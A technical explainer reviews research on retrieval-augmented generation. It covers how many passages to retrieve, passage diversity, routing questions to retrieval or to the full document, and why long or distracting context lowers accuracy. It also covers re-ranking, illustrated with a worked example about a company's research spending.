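Search quality often matters more than the number of passages. Ak and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five pages from each of several search methods. With a keyword search, the top five included an evidence page for 66% of questions, and the model scored 40.7%. With a search over page images, those figures were 89% and 50.8%. In *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered 54.1% of trivia questions with no passages, 84.1% with five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer, and 55.5% with five from a search of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. Ten passages did at least as well as five in all the paper's main settings, but they could not make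 up for a poor search.

When a model runs its own searches, a larger k may not change what it reads. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20 for two models that had received a wrong hint. The share of gold documents among the results rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). The models opened a gold page no more often than before, so they left much of the extra evidence unopened.

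The benefit of including more passages also depends on how high the useful ones rank. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passages given to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two-fact questions from HotpotQA, going from 2 passages to 24 raised the score by 33 points. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several answers, the same increase made no clear difference, because the top five passages already held about 71% of the answers in the pool. Across their question sets, they found no detectable gain beyond 12 passages.

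Liu and colleagues also tried splitting the same passages over several requests. One request with 24 passages recovered 25.3% of the correct answers, while twelve requests with two passages each recovered 39.7%. Repeating the same two passages twelve times recovered only 25.7%, so the gain came mostly from using different passages in each request. But the measure counts correct answers anywhere in the twelve responses and ignores wrong ones, so it suits a user who wants a long list of candidates to check better than one who needs a single correct answer.

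### Choosing passages for what they add

Plain search scores each passage alone, so the top ten may repeat one fact ten times. An alternative is to choose the passages as a set. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the question into ten sub-questions.
2. A search ranks 100 candidate documents.
3. A second model estimates, for each document and each sub-question, whether the one answers the other.
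4. The software repeatedly picks the document that answers the most sub-questions still open, and breaks ties by search score.

Suppose the analyst asks how much Harrow's research spending rose in 2025, why it rose, and what the company plans next. The scores in this example are invented.

| Page | Search score | How much? | Why? | What next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63, table in the accounts | 0.82 | yes | | |
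| 5, highlights | 0.80 | yes | | |
| 80, one division's spending | 0.78 | | | |
| 12, chair's letter | 0.75 | | | yes |
| 41, review of operations | 0.70 | | yes | |

The three highest-scoring pages are 63, 5 and 80, which together answer only one part of the question. The greedy method also picks page 63 first, but it then skips page 5, which adds nothing new, and picks pages 12 and 41. Those three pages cover all three parts. If the estimates in step 3 are right, the greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would cover.

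On 56 broad questions from TREC RAG 2024, a shared test for retrieval systems, the full method raised the share of reference facts found in the top ten documents from 74.4% to 77.0%. Choosing documents with perfect knowledge of which facts each one contained would have reached 85.8%. The gain was larger on a score that also rewards putting new facts early, which rose from 0.625 to 0.702.

Better document selection hardly changed the answers. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B ten documents and asked for about twelve sentences. With perfect selection, the documents contained 88.8% of the facts and the answers contained 24.7%. These figures were 79.9% and 26.6% with the estimated selection, and 79.1% and 23.9% with ordinary ranking. None of the differences between the answers was statistically reliable, and across two collections combined, the greedy method beat ordinary ranking by 0.3 points.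 The model used only about three in ten of the facts in the documents, so better selection had little room to help. Asking the model to name the documents it had under-used and then rewrite its answer helped more. After two such rounds, the share of the most important facts that it stated in full rose from 33.8% to 42.4%.

Short answers may benefit more from choosing passages as a set, since one missing fact can make the whole answer wrong. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) chose five chunks from 200 candidates, using the same sub-questions in every condition. Choosing them as a set raised exact match by 2.6 to 3.4 points over scoring each chunk separately, and took 60 milliseconds longer.

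### Duplicated and varied evidence

Repetition might still help a model, since a second statement of a fact can confirm the first. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using documents about invented events so that no model could answer from memory. They took 1,900 questions, each with five documents in different styles, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. GPT-4o could answer each question from any one of its documents alone. They then gave four small models one document, five copies of it, five paraphrases of it, or all five different documents.

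| Input | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five different documents | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Adding copies or paraphrases barely changed scores, while adding different documents raised them by 11 to 24 points. Ross and colleagues credit the variety of styles, but much of the gain could come from the encyclopedia entry that is always in the set of five, since that was the easiest style to read. In a separate comparison by style, which used 2,756 questions instead of 1,900, Llama 8B scored 84.6% from an encyclopedia entry alone and Gemma scored 82.4%, which is more than it scored with all five. Extra documents may help because one of them states the fact plainly. Under either explanation, it is better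 to add different documents than copies, since a copy never states the fact more plainly than the original.

Real collections rarely offer five independent accounts of a fact, and forcing variety can push out the passage needed to answer the question. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) found that diversifying the results lowered answer quality when the candidates held few near-duplicates. It helped when the question needed several pieces of evidence and near-copies were filling the top k. Overlapping chunks, which many pipelines use, create such near-copies. Their rule estimates how many distinct documents the top k contains and diversifies only if that number is below the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. For the original Harrow question, which needs one piece, the rule leaves the ordinary ranking unchanged.

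### Giving each question its own amount of text

Because questions differ in how many passages they need, a system can choose the number for each question. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) groups similar questions in advance, estimates how many passages (k) each group needs, and uses that number for new questions in the group. Questions in easy groups used up to 14% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. In one case where hard questions asked for lists of medical treatments, the answers identified up to about 17% more of the treatments.

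Routing goes further and sends some questions to retrieval and others to the full document. Li and colleagues' Self-Route of 2024, the starting point for this work, sends the full document whenever the model declines to answer from the retrieved chunks. Chen and colleagues instead have a model choose before any search, from the question and basic facts about the document. With Qwen3-235B answering, and a grader scoring each answer from 0 to 4, the results on their main test were:

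| Method | Average score | Questions sent to the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 3.32 | 0% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41.1% |
| Choose before searching | 3.47 | 29.1% |
| Always send the full document | 3.46 | 100% |

Choosing the input first did as well as always using full input, but used it for fewer than a third of questions. At the Harrow prices without caching, that share would cost about 22 cents a question, against 31 cents for Self-Route and 70 cents for always sending the report. The router is less impressive than the table suggests. It picked the better input for 72% of questions, but always choosing retrieval would have been right for 66%, because ties count as wins for retrieval. On a second test, with multiple-choice questions, the same model averaged 0.49 with the router, 0.46 with retrieval and 0.47 with full input, so no choice of input gained much.

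A system can also use the model's uncertainty to decide when to send the full text. In a second paper, *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words in the first 30 tokens of its answer. If the spread passed a threshold, the system dropped the answer and sent the full text. On one benchmark, it did this for 18.2% of questions and scored 56.9%, compared with 41.2% for retrieval alone and 58.4% for full input.

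Part of the gain comes from switching models, because the retrieval answers came from Llama 4 Maverick and the full-input answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain also seems too large for the share of questions escalated. To add 15.7 points by escalating 18.2% of questions, the system would have to turn at least 86% of those from wrong to right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 58% right overall. The most likely explanation is that the 18.2% leaves out questions that the system sent straight to full input without trying retrieval.

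The possible gain from a perfect router is uncertain. Ak and colleagues took three of their strongest pipelines and counted a question as correct if any of them answered it correctly. This gave 75.6% on one benchmark, 13 percentage points more than the best single pipeline. A router that chose a pipeline by the type of evidence, such as a chart or a table, gained almost none of those points. Even a perfect router probably couldn't gain all of them, because three attempts at a question are more likely to include a correct answer than one, even when no pipeline suits the question better than the others.

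### Working out k for the Harrow report

Suppose the analyst's firm writes 300 questions about reports like Harrow's, each with its answer on one page, and runs them at five values of k. It logs whether the search found the page and scores the answers. In this example, the model is right 10% of the time when the page is missing. That figure and the others are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which coverage rises quickly and then slowly, and accuracy with the page present falls slightly as the input grows.

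| Pages sent | Page found | Correct when found | Overall accuracy | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 84% | 55.9% | $0.007 |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 70.6% | $0.021 |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 74.8% | $0.035 |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 75.8% | $0.070 |
| 20 | 96% | 76% | 73.4% | $0.140 |

Going from five pages to ten gains 0.04 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 2.8 points on newly covered questions and loses 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8 points on the others, a net gain of 1 point. Going from ten to twenty gains 1.3 points and loses 3.8. Accuracy is highest at ten pages, but the firm should probably choose five, because each additional correct answer costs about 33 cents when going from three pages to five and $3.50 when going from five to ten. The test is also too small to confirm the 1-point gain from using ten pages. If 5% of answers changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, detecting that gain would take about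 7,000 questions.

Retrieving ten pages becomes a reasonable choice when a question needs two of them, such as a comparison of Harrow with a competitor. If the search finds each needed page independently, five pages per question include both for 0.90² = 81% of questions, and ten include both for 0.94² = 88%. With the same accuracies as before, going from five to ten pages raises overall accuracy from 68.3% to 71.9%, at about $1 for each additional correct answer. Twenty pages would lower it to 70.8%.

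Sending ten pages also costs the same as sending the whole report once the provider has cached the report. A firm that asks many questions about one report should therefore also test the full report before settling on ten pages, particularly if it uses one of the models that did better with full documents in VELD-QA.

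## Why extra text can lower accuracy when the evidence is present

Sending the whole Harrow report instead of page 63 alone makes the input a hundred times longer, places the table deep inside it, far from the question at the end, and adds pages with figures that look like the answer. Any of these changes could cause a wrong answer, and comparing gold pages with full documents can't show which one did.

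The right remedy depends on why accuracy drops. Reordering passages helps only if position is the problem, and removing distractors (lookalike pages) does little if the problem is length. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of length, position and distractors by changing one and holding the others as steady as they can.

### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models can often solve and split each into the question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence first and the question last, with filler between them, initially from essays by the investor Paul Graham. Keeping the evidence in one block at the start made it as easy as possible to find.

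In a separate run, Du and colleagues tested whether the model could still find the evidence by asking it to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, less than a quarter of its maximum input length, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, the same number as with no filler. Its accuracy on the problems still fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost nearly two-thirds of its margin over guessing.

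The copying check was less conclusive on other tasks. On school maths problems, Llama's accuracy fell by 12.3 points at 30,000 tokens and its rate of perfect copies fell by 10.1, so trouble finding the evidence could explain most of that loss. The results were clearer on a toy task that listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. With 7,500 tokens of filler, the model copied 92% of these problems perfectly but solved only 37%, down from 96%.

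Because essays might distract a model, Du and colleagues then replaced them with blank space, first between the evidence and the question, and then before both, so that the evidence was next to the question. In another variant, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it. The model then worked from the same tokens as in the short problem, but with a gap of 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost at 30,000 tokens.

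| Filler | Multiple choice | Sum of three variables | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 24.2 | 85.0 | 12.3 |
| Blank space between them | 20.2 | 48.0 | 7.0 |
| Blank space before both | 19.4 | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Masked filler between them | 21.1 | 50.0 | 19.6 |

On the multiple-choice problems, the kind of filler hardly mattered. Every variant lowered accuracy by 19 to 24 points, so the content of the essays explains about five points at most. On the sums, both content and distance mattered. Blank space lowered accuracy a little over half as much as essays did, and moving the evidence next to the question more than halved the remaining loss.

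The masked runs should be read with some caution. On the maths problems, masked filler lowered accuracy more than essays did, which is odd if masking only removes a distraction. Models probably never see masked gaps of that size in training, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. Du and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and the results vary erratically. On the sums, masked filler lowered accuracy by 70 points at 26,250 tokens and by 50 points at 30,000.

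### Reciting the evidence first

The multiple-choice prompt required the model to reply with only the number of an option, so it couldn't restate the problem before answering. Du and colleagues add that step by having the model first copy the relevant evidence from the long input, then answer from a new prompt containing only the copy and the question. For the Harrow report, the first request would return the table from page 63, and the second would contain only that table and the question about the 2025 figure.

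On maths problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, reciting raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points without the padding, so not all of the 31-point gain came from offsetting the effect of length. GPT-4o gained 2 to 4 points on the harder of two question sets, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

The method doesn't reduce the input, because the first request still includes the whole document. It also depends on the model copying the evidence accurately. If the model copies the chair's letter instead, it can't find the right figure in the second request. Du and colleagues didn't report the open-weight models' results on GPT-4o's question sets, because copying errors lowered the models' scores below those from asking the question directly.

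How much a model gains from a shorter input also depends on how well it reads short inputs. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters at four input lengths, and all three used the evidence less well as the input grew. Two Qwen models regained nearly all the benefit of the evidence when given it in compact form. Gemma 3 12B regained less, which is consistent with its score of only 39% on VELD-QA when given the gold pages.

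### Length and newer models

Larger models of the same generation lost much less accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and none on the sums, but 7 on the maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same maths problems, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary.

Input length now barely affects how accurately the best models look up a single fact. Banerjee and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in book extracts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens, and required both the right answer and the right line number. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length, and GPT-5 dropped only to 94% at the longest. The older o3-mini was down to 19% at 700,000 characters.

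Longer inputs lower scores more when the evidence is scattered. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared inputs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length within the same tasks. The longer inputs scored about 2.0 points lower when the evidence was widely dispersed and 1.1 points lower when it was not. These losses are small, but the comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths in each task.

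Input length can also affect how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a self-contained problem, so the problem came at the end of the input and the model did not need to find anything in the plays. They tested models on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and counted the tokens each model wrote while reasoning.

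| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 11,121 | 7,619 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 12,364 | 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 3,638 | 2,047 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 89.6% | 12,927 | 10,922 |

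Three points is about six questions, so only the loss for gpt-oss-120b is clearly larger than noise. On 400 olympiad maths problems, however, all five models lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Rodionov and colleagues also tested two models with mathematical proofs instead of Shakespeare and got nearly the same results.

The models did not seem confused by the plays. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B mentioned them briefly, if at all. It took nearly as many tokens to find its first candidate answer (698, compared with 797 without the plays), but then did much less checking. To test whether the surrounding text caused this, they took reasoning that was almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model generate them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added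 text before the problem, although the reasoning up to the cut was identical.

Less checking may not fully explain the lost accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues made Gemma 4 recheck its olympiad answers with the plays still in the input, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the plays and made it recheck the same reasoning, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% against 74.5% on the problems alone. Finding the $48 million figure takes almost no reasoning, so this effect should barely matter there. It could lower accuracy more on a question that takes more reasoning, such as which Harrow division's research spending grew fastest relative to its sales.

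A model that works well at one input length may fail at a longer one. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually, but GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. Builders therefore need to test models at the length of their real documents. These results don't separate the effect of length from other causes of decline.

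### Where the evidence sits

The best-known position effect comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues moved one relevant document through a list of irrelevant ones. Models did best when it was near the start or the end. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. They repeated the test on newer models, giving each model 20 documents per question and trying the relevant one at five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

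The accuracy gap between the best and worst positions can't be negative, so noise alone makes it positive. With 500 questions at each position and accuracy around 80%, chance could produce a gap of two or three points, which is enough to explain the results for the largest models. Most models still did slightly worse with the relevant document in the middle, so position probably has a small effect. Letting DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering made their accuracy more uniform across positions.

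These tests use random documents as the surrounding text, but a search returns passages that resemble the question. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied both situations in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* They first gave the model only one irrelevant passage at a time and told it to abstain if the passage held no answer. They measured each passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway, and called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones.

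The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B when one relevant passage takes each of five places in the input.

| Other four passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak distractors | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard distractor, in 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard distractor, in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

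Moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by up to 4.3 points, while adding a single hard distractor lowered it by five to eight. On average, the distractor did more harm in fifth place, right before the question, than in third. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the model was asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the second passage mentioned the 2002 Winter Games. The model answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games was in fifth place, and 2002 when that passage was in third.

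With real search results, the order of the passages made almost no difference. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages from a search with a re-ranker in several ways, including two designed around the model's preferred positions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.5% to 71.7% across the arrangements, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3% to 75.5%. No arrangement differed significantly from random order.

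Their explanation is that a search ranks both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top, so putting the top-ranked passages in the positions the model uses most increases the influence of both, and the effects roughly cancel. Over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. Stronger search methods found more relevant passages but also harder distractors. The tests used only short factual questions with five passages, so the result may not hold for a 100-page report. Gabín, Perez and Parapar found that ordering effects with real search depend on the model and the quality of the search.

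### Text that resembles the answer

Adding distractors normally makes the input longer, so a test of distractors has to keep the length the same. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) did this in *The First Drop of Ink*, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Each input held one passage with the answer among others of similar length. Some of these were hard distractors, which came from a BM25 search for the question and were checked by a model to make sure they lacked the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. Gao and colleagues varied the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100%.

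Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 10%, and only slightly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with a repeated sentence as filler, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm. The same pattern appeared with a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, though each setting had only 200 questions. Gao and colleagues also found that filtering passages helped mainly by shortening the input. Removing hard distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained.

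In VELD-QA, the harm from extra pages depended on the model. Sourati and colleagues found every gold page among the top three for 85% of their table and layout questions, so the average losses for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra split as follows:

evidence found: 0.85 × 1.9 to 4.2 points = 1.6 to 3.6 points

evidence missed: 0.15 × 35 to 39 points = 5.2 to 5.8 points

In a run with matched prompts, missed pages accounted for 63% of GPT-5.4's accuracy gap between gold and retrieved pages. For the two Gemini models, 83 to 88% of the gap came from questions where every gold page was retrieved, mostly because the models misread the right page. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the loss with every gold page present was 25.9 points (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 30.2).

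Length is unlikely to have caused the Gemini errors, because the retrieved input was at most three pages long. The extra pages came from the same document and matched the question, so they were the kind of text most likely to interfere. Sourati and colleagues did not test random pages from the same file, which would have shown how much of the harm came from the extra pages' similarity to the question.

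Extra text may also interfere more when a model has trouble reading the evidence. Tables from financial reports were the hardest part of VELD-QA, with the nine models averaging 28.9% on gold pages and 17.1% on retrieved ones. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the tables to the gold pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. A builder can't supply hand-made copies, but using software to extract the table on page 63 as text might help more with the Harrow question than removing a few pages would.

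### How attention could produce these effects

The measurements above show that accuracy falls, but the reasons inside the model are less certain. One candidate is attention, the step by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a score for how relevant it seems, and the model converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If all passages are the same length, the share that goes to the evidence is roughly

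share = e^g / (e^g + H × e^h + R × e^r)

where g, h and r are the scores of the evidence, of a hard distractor and of an unrelated passage, and H and R are the numbers of distractors and unrelated passages. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with scores of about 9, 8 and 1. With 100 other passages, those scores give:

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
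| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |

The curve has the same shape as the fall in accuracy. It also suggests why removing only some distractors helps less than expected, since removing half of ten raises the evidence's share of attention only from 21% to 35%. Unrelated text matters far less. About 10,000 unrelated passages, over a million tokens, would take as much attention from the evidence as nine or ten hard distractors. If competition for attention were the only problem, a top-ten list that included page 63 would be about as harmful as the full Harrow report.

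Gao and colleagues derived the curve mathematically and report that, in the parts of the model that fetch information from the input, hard distractors score nearly as high as the evidence. The link from attention to accuracy is less well supported, because it rests on earlier findings that the two are correlated. A real model also combines many sets of attention shares across many layers.

This account can't explain Du and colleagues' masked runs. Masked tokens drop out of the sum, so the formula predicts no loss, yet Llama lost 21 points on the multiple-choice problems. The remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama and Mistral encode position so that the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards certain positions, making them worse at handling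 distances they have rarely seen. This is a conjecture, since they didn't change the training to test it. It also can't explain the loss when blank space came before the evidence, because the distance to the question was then the same as in the short problem. In that case the blank tokens could still draw attention away from the evidence, so the two losses may have separate causes.

The design of these models may also explain the weak middle. Each token can draw only on those before it, so early text has more chances to influence later processing, while position encoding favours text close to the question. *The Cost of Context* (2026) gives this explanation in its review of earlier work. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) goes further, arguing mathematically that the weakness is inevitable in such models. Its measurements come from the first 100 training steps of a model with half a billion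 parameters, during which the relative weakness grew. Li and colleagues found small gaps in fully trained large models, which suggests that later training can overcome most of the weakness.

### What the hidden states show

Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token. The final layer's vector for the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared this vector with and without retrieved documents in three models of 17 to 80 billion parameters. They tested relevant documents, distracting documents, and random documents that a search had returned for a different question.

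Random documents moved the vector furthest from its position with no document, and large shifts were associated with refusals. When given a random document, Gemma 3 27B refused to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer without one. The version without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, still correctly answered 89.4% of the questions it could answer without a document. Relevant documents moved the vector much less, even when the model didn't know the answer.

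The states also changed from layer to layer. In Llama 4, the states for random documents separated from the rest by about layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents overlapped until about layer 35 and never separated completely. This fits the finding that distracting documents do more harm than random ones, since the model seems to separate them from relevant documents late and incompletely.

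Yeh and Li also gave the models one relevant document with three distracting ones. The vectors stayed close to those for the relevant document alone, and they conclude that models can suppress the noise. Their accuracy figures don't support that for questions the models couldn't answer without documents. On such questions from Natural Questions, adding the distracting documents lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points in all three models, for example from 62.1% to 47.8% for Gemma. The plots reduce each vector to two dimensions, which can hide a difference large enough to change an answer.

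In the later layers, the hidden states for relevant documents moved back towards those for no document. Yeh and Li interpret this as the model relying on its own knowledge instead of the text, which would help explain why some answers stay wrong when the evidence is present. But the states may become similar only because the model is about to answer in both cases, whereas with a random document it is about to refuse. Testing this would require altering the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes.

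## Re-ranking and ordering the retrieved passages

An embedding search tends to rank passages that only resemble the evidence close to the evidence itself, so developers often add a re-ranker, a slower second model, to tell them apart.

### How a re-ranker reads a passage

The first search represents each page with a single stored vector. The usual re-ranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage as a single text, so it can relate any word of the question to any word of the passage. It outputs one number that estimates how relevant the passage is. Bal and Puhan give the example of someone asking how bacteria evade ciprofloxacin. A passage on fluoroquinolone resistance in *E. coli* helps answer this because ciprofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, but the passage's vector may be only moderately close to the question's.

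Suppose page 63 of the Harrow report is a page of accounts on which research is one of twenty cost lines. Its vector mostly reflects wages, materials and depreciation, so the search ranks it 18th, behind pages that discuss research throughout. The re-ranker then scores each of the search's top 30 pages. The scores below are invented.

| Page | Rank in first search | Re-ranker score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
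| 80, one division's research spending | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 63, cost table in the accounts | 18 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 12, chair's letter with the 2026 plan | 1 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 41, review of operations | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 27, list of patents | 7 | 0.12 | 5 |
| 31, research staff | 4 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 22, profile of the chief engineer | 5 | 0.04 | 8 |

With the re-ranker, a pipeline that sends five pages includes page 63, which it would otherwise have missed. The worst distractors, the pages with the misleading figures of $19 million and $55 million, are still in the input because they are also about research spending.

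The re-ranker has to process every candidate for each new question. Thirty pages come to about 21,000 tokens, six times as much as the five pages the answering model reads. This is practical because re-rankers are usually much smaller than answering models, but scoring a large collection for every question would be very slow. Bal and Puhan's re-ranker scored 30 candidates per question from an index of 45,491 chunks. With that limit, a re-ranker can't recover a page that the first search ranked 31st.

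### Three changes at once

Adding a re-ranker can change which passages reach the model, how many reach it, and in what order. In the Harrow example, pages 63 and 27 replace pages 31 and 22, and the remaining pages change places. A builder who trusts the new ranking might also send three pages instead of five. If accuracy then rises, any of these changes could be the cause. It matters which one, because a builder can shorten a list or sort it by page number without a re-ranker.

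Studies often mix the three. In *EncouRAGe*, a software framework for testing retrieval pipelines, Strich, Scharfenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the re-ranker in their main comparison as reordering the ten documents the search returned. Reordering can't change how many of those ten are relevant, yet on HotpotQA the share of relevant documents found in the top ten fell from 82.5% to 78.4%. Either the set of documents also changed or the runs differed in some other way, so the change in answer scores there doesn't measure the effect of order.

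### The same passages in a different order

Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by giving each model the same lines twice, ranked once by embedding similarity and once by a re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B. The lines came from their long book extracts with hidden facts. Four models answered eight questions at each of five input sizes. Accuracy was higher with the re-ranked order in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and size, the same in three and lower in two. The table averages the four models.

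| Lines supplied | Characters | Similarity order | Re-ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 45,742 | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| 340 | 72,493 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| 422 | 93,694 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| 530 | 113,052 | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| 920 | 217,152 | 62.5% | 84.4% |

Across the 160 answers in each order, the number correct rose from 114 to 137. This is a large effect, but the test was narrow. The eight questions rest on only two facts, that a character is vegan or is lactose intolerant, each worded in two ways and asked both directly and indirectly. Each combination was scored on just these eight questions, so one answer is worth 12.5 percentage points, and seven of the 15 gains and both losses were each a difference of one answer. Because the 20 combinations share the same questions, they are also far from 20 independent tests.

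The design also made similarity order look poor. Banerjee and colleagues cut each list as soon as it held the evidence for every question, so for at least one question the search had ranked a needed line last. In the longest extract, the re-ranker placed the evidence for direct questions first and the evidence for indirect questions within the top 149 lines. The test therefore compared evidence scattered through hundreds of lines with evidence gathered near the start.

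That helps reconcile the result with that of Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that no arrangement of five retrieved passages differed significantly from random order. With five passages, the evidence can move by at most four places. A builder who sends five pages of the Harrow report will probably gain little from reordering them, while one who sends several hundred short chunks may gain more.

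### Choosing better passages

The same re-ranker also reduced the amount of text that a pipeline has to send to the model. For extracts of a million characters, the embedding search had to return 920 lines to include the evidence for every indirect question, such as who cannot eat Brandade. After re-ranking, 149 lines were enough, and they contained about a tenth as many characters. For direct questions, re-ranking cut the number from 104 lines to one. However, the re-ranker has to score at least 920 candidates to move up a line that the search ranked 920th, so a pipeline that re-ranks the usual 30 to 100 would have missed that line.

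The gains are smaller on ordinary technical documents. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, Belo, Guimarães and Soares (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B grade retrieved passages about space debris from 0 to 3 for relevance. With chunks of up to 2,000 tokens, re-ranking raised the share of top-three passages graded 3 from 39.7% to 44.8%, or about one more such passage for every six or seven questions. With 512-token chunks, the share rose from 42.5% to 48.4%, a similar gain.

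Belo and colleagues did not test whether those better passages led to better answers. In their answer test, they gave Llama 3 8B the correct passage and four random ones, without using a re-ranker. The model answered 56 of 60 questions correctly, compared with 3 of 60 with no passages.

*SciRerankBench* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the models' answers as well as the ranking of passages. It tested thirteen re-rankers on scientific abstracts. Each re-ranker reduced 100 candidates to ten, which were passed to eleven open-weight models. When 95 of the 100 candidates were random, most re-rankers placed nearly all the relevant passages in the top ten. Passages that only resembled relevant ones were harder to filter out. Cross-encoders did best on these, while ColBERT and LLM2Vec, which encode the question and the passage separately, placed only 45% and 33% of the relevant passages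 in the top ten.

Results were also poor when some candidates had false facts edited into them. This is expected because a re-ranker estimates relevance, not truth. A page stating that Harrow spent $84 million on research in 2025 would be as relevant to the analyst's question as page 63.

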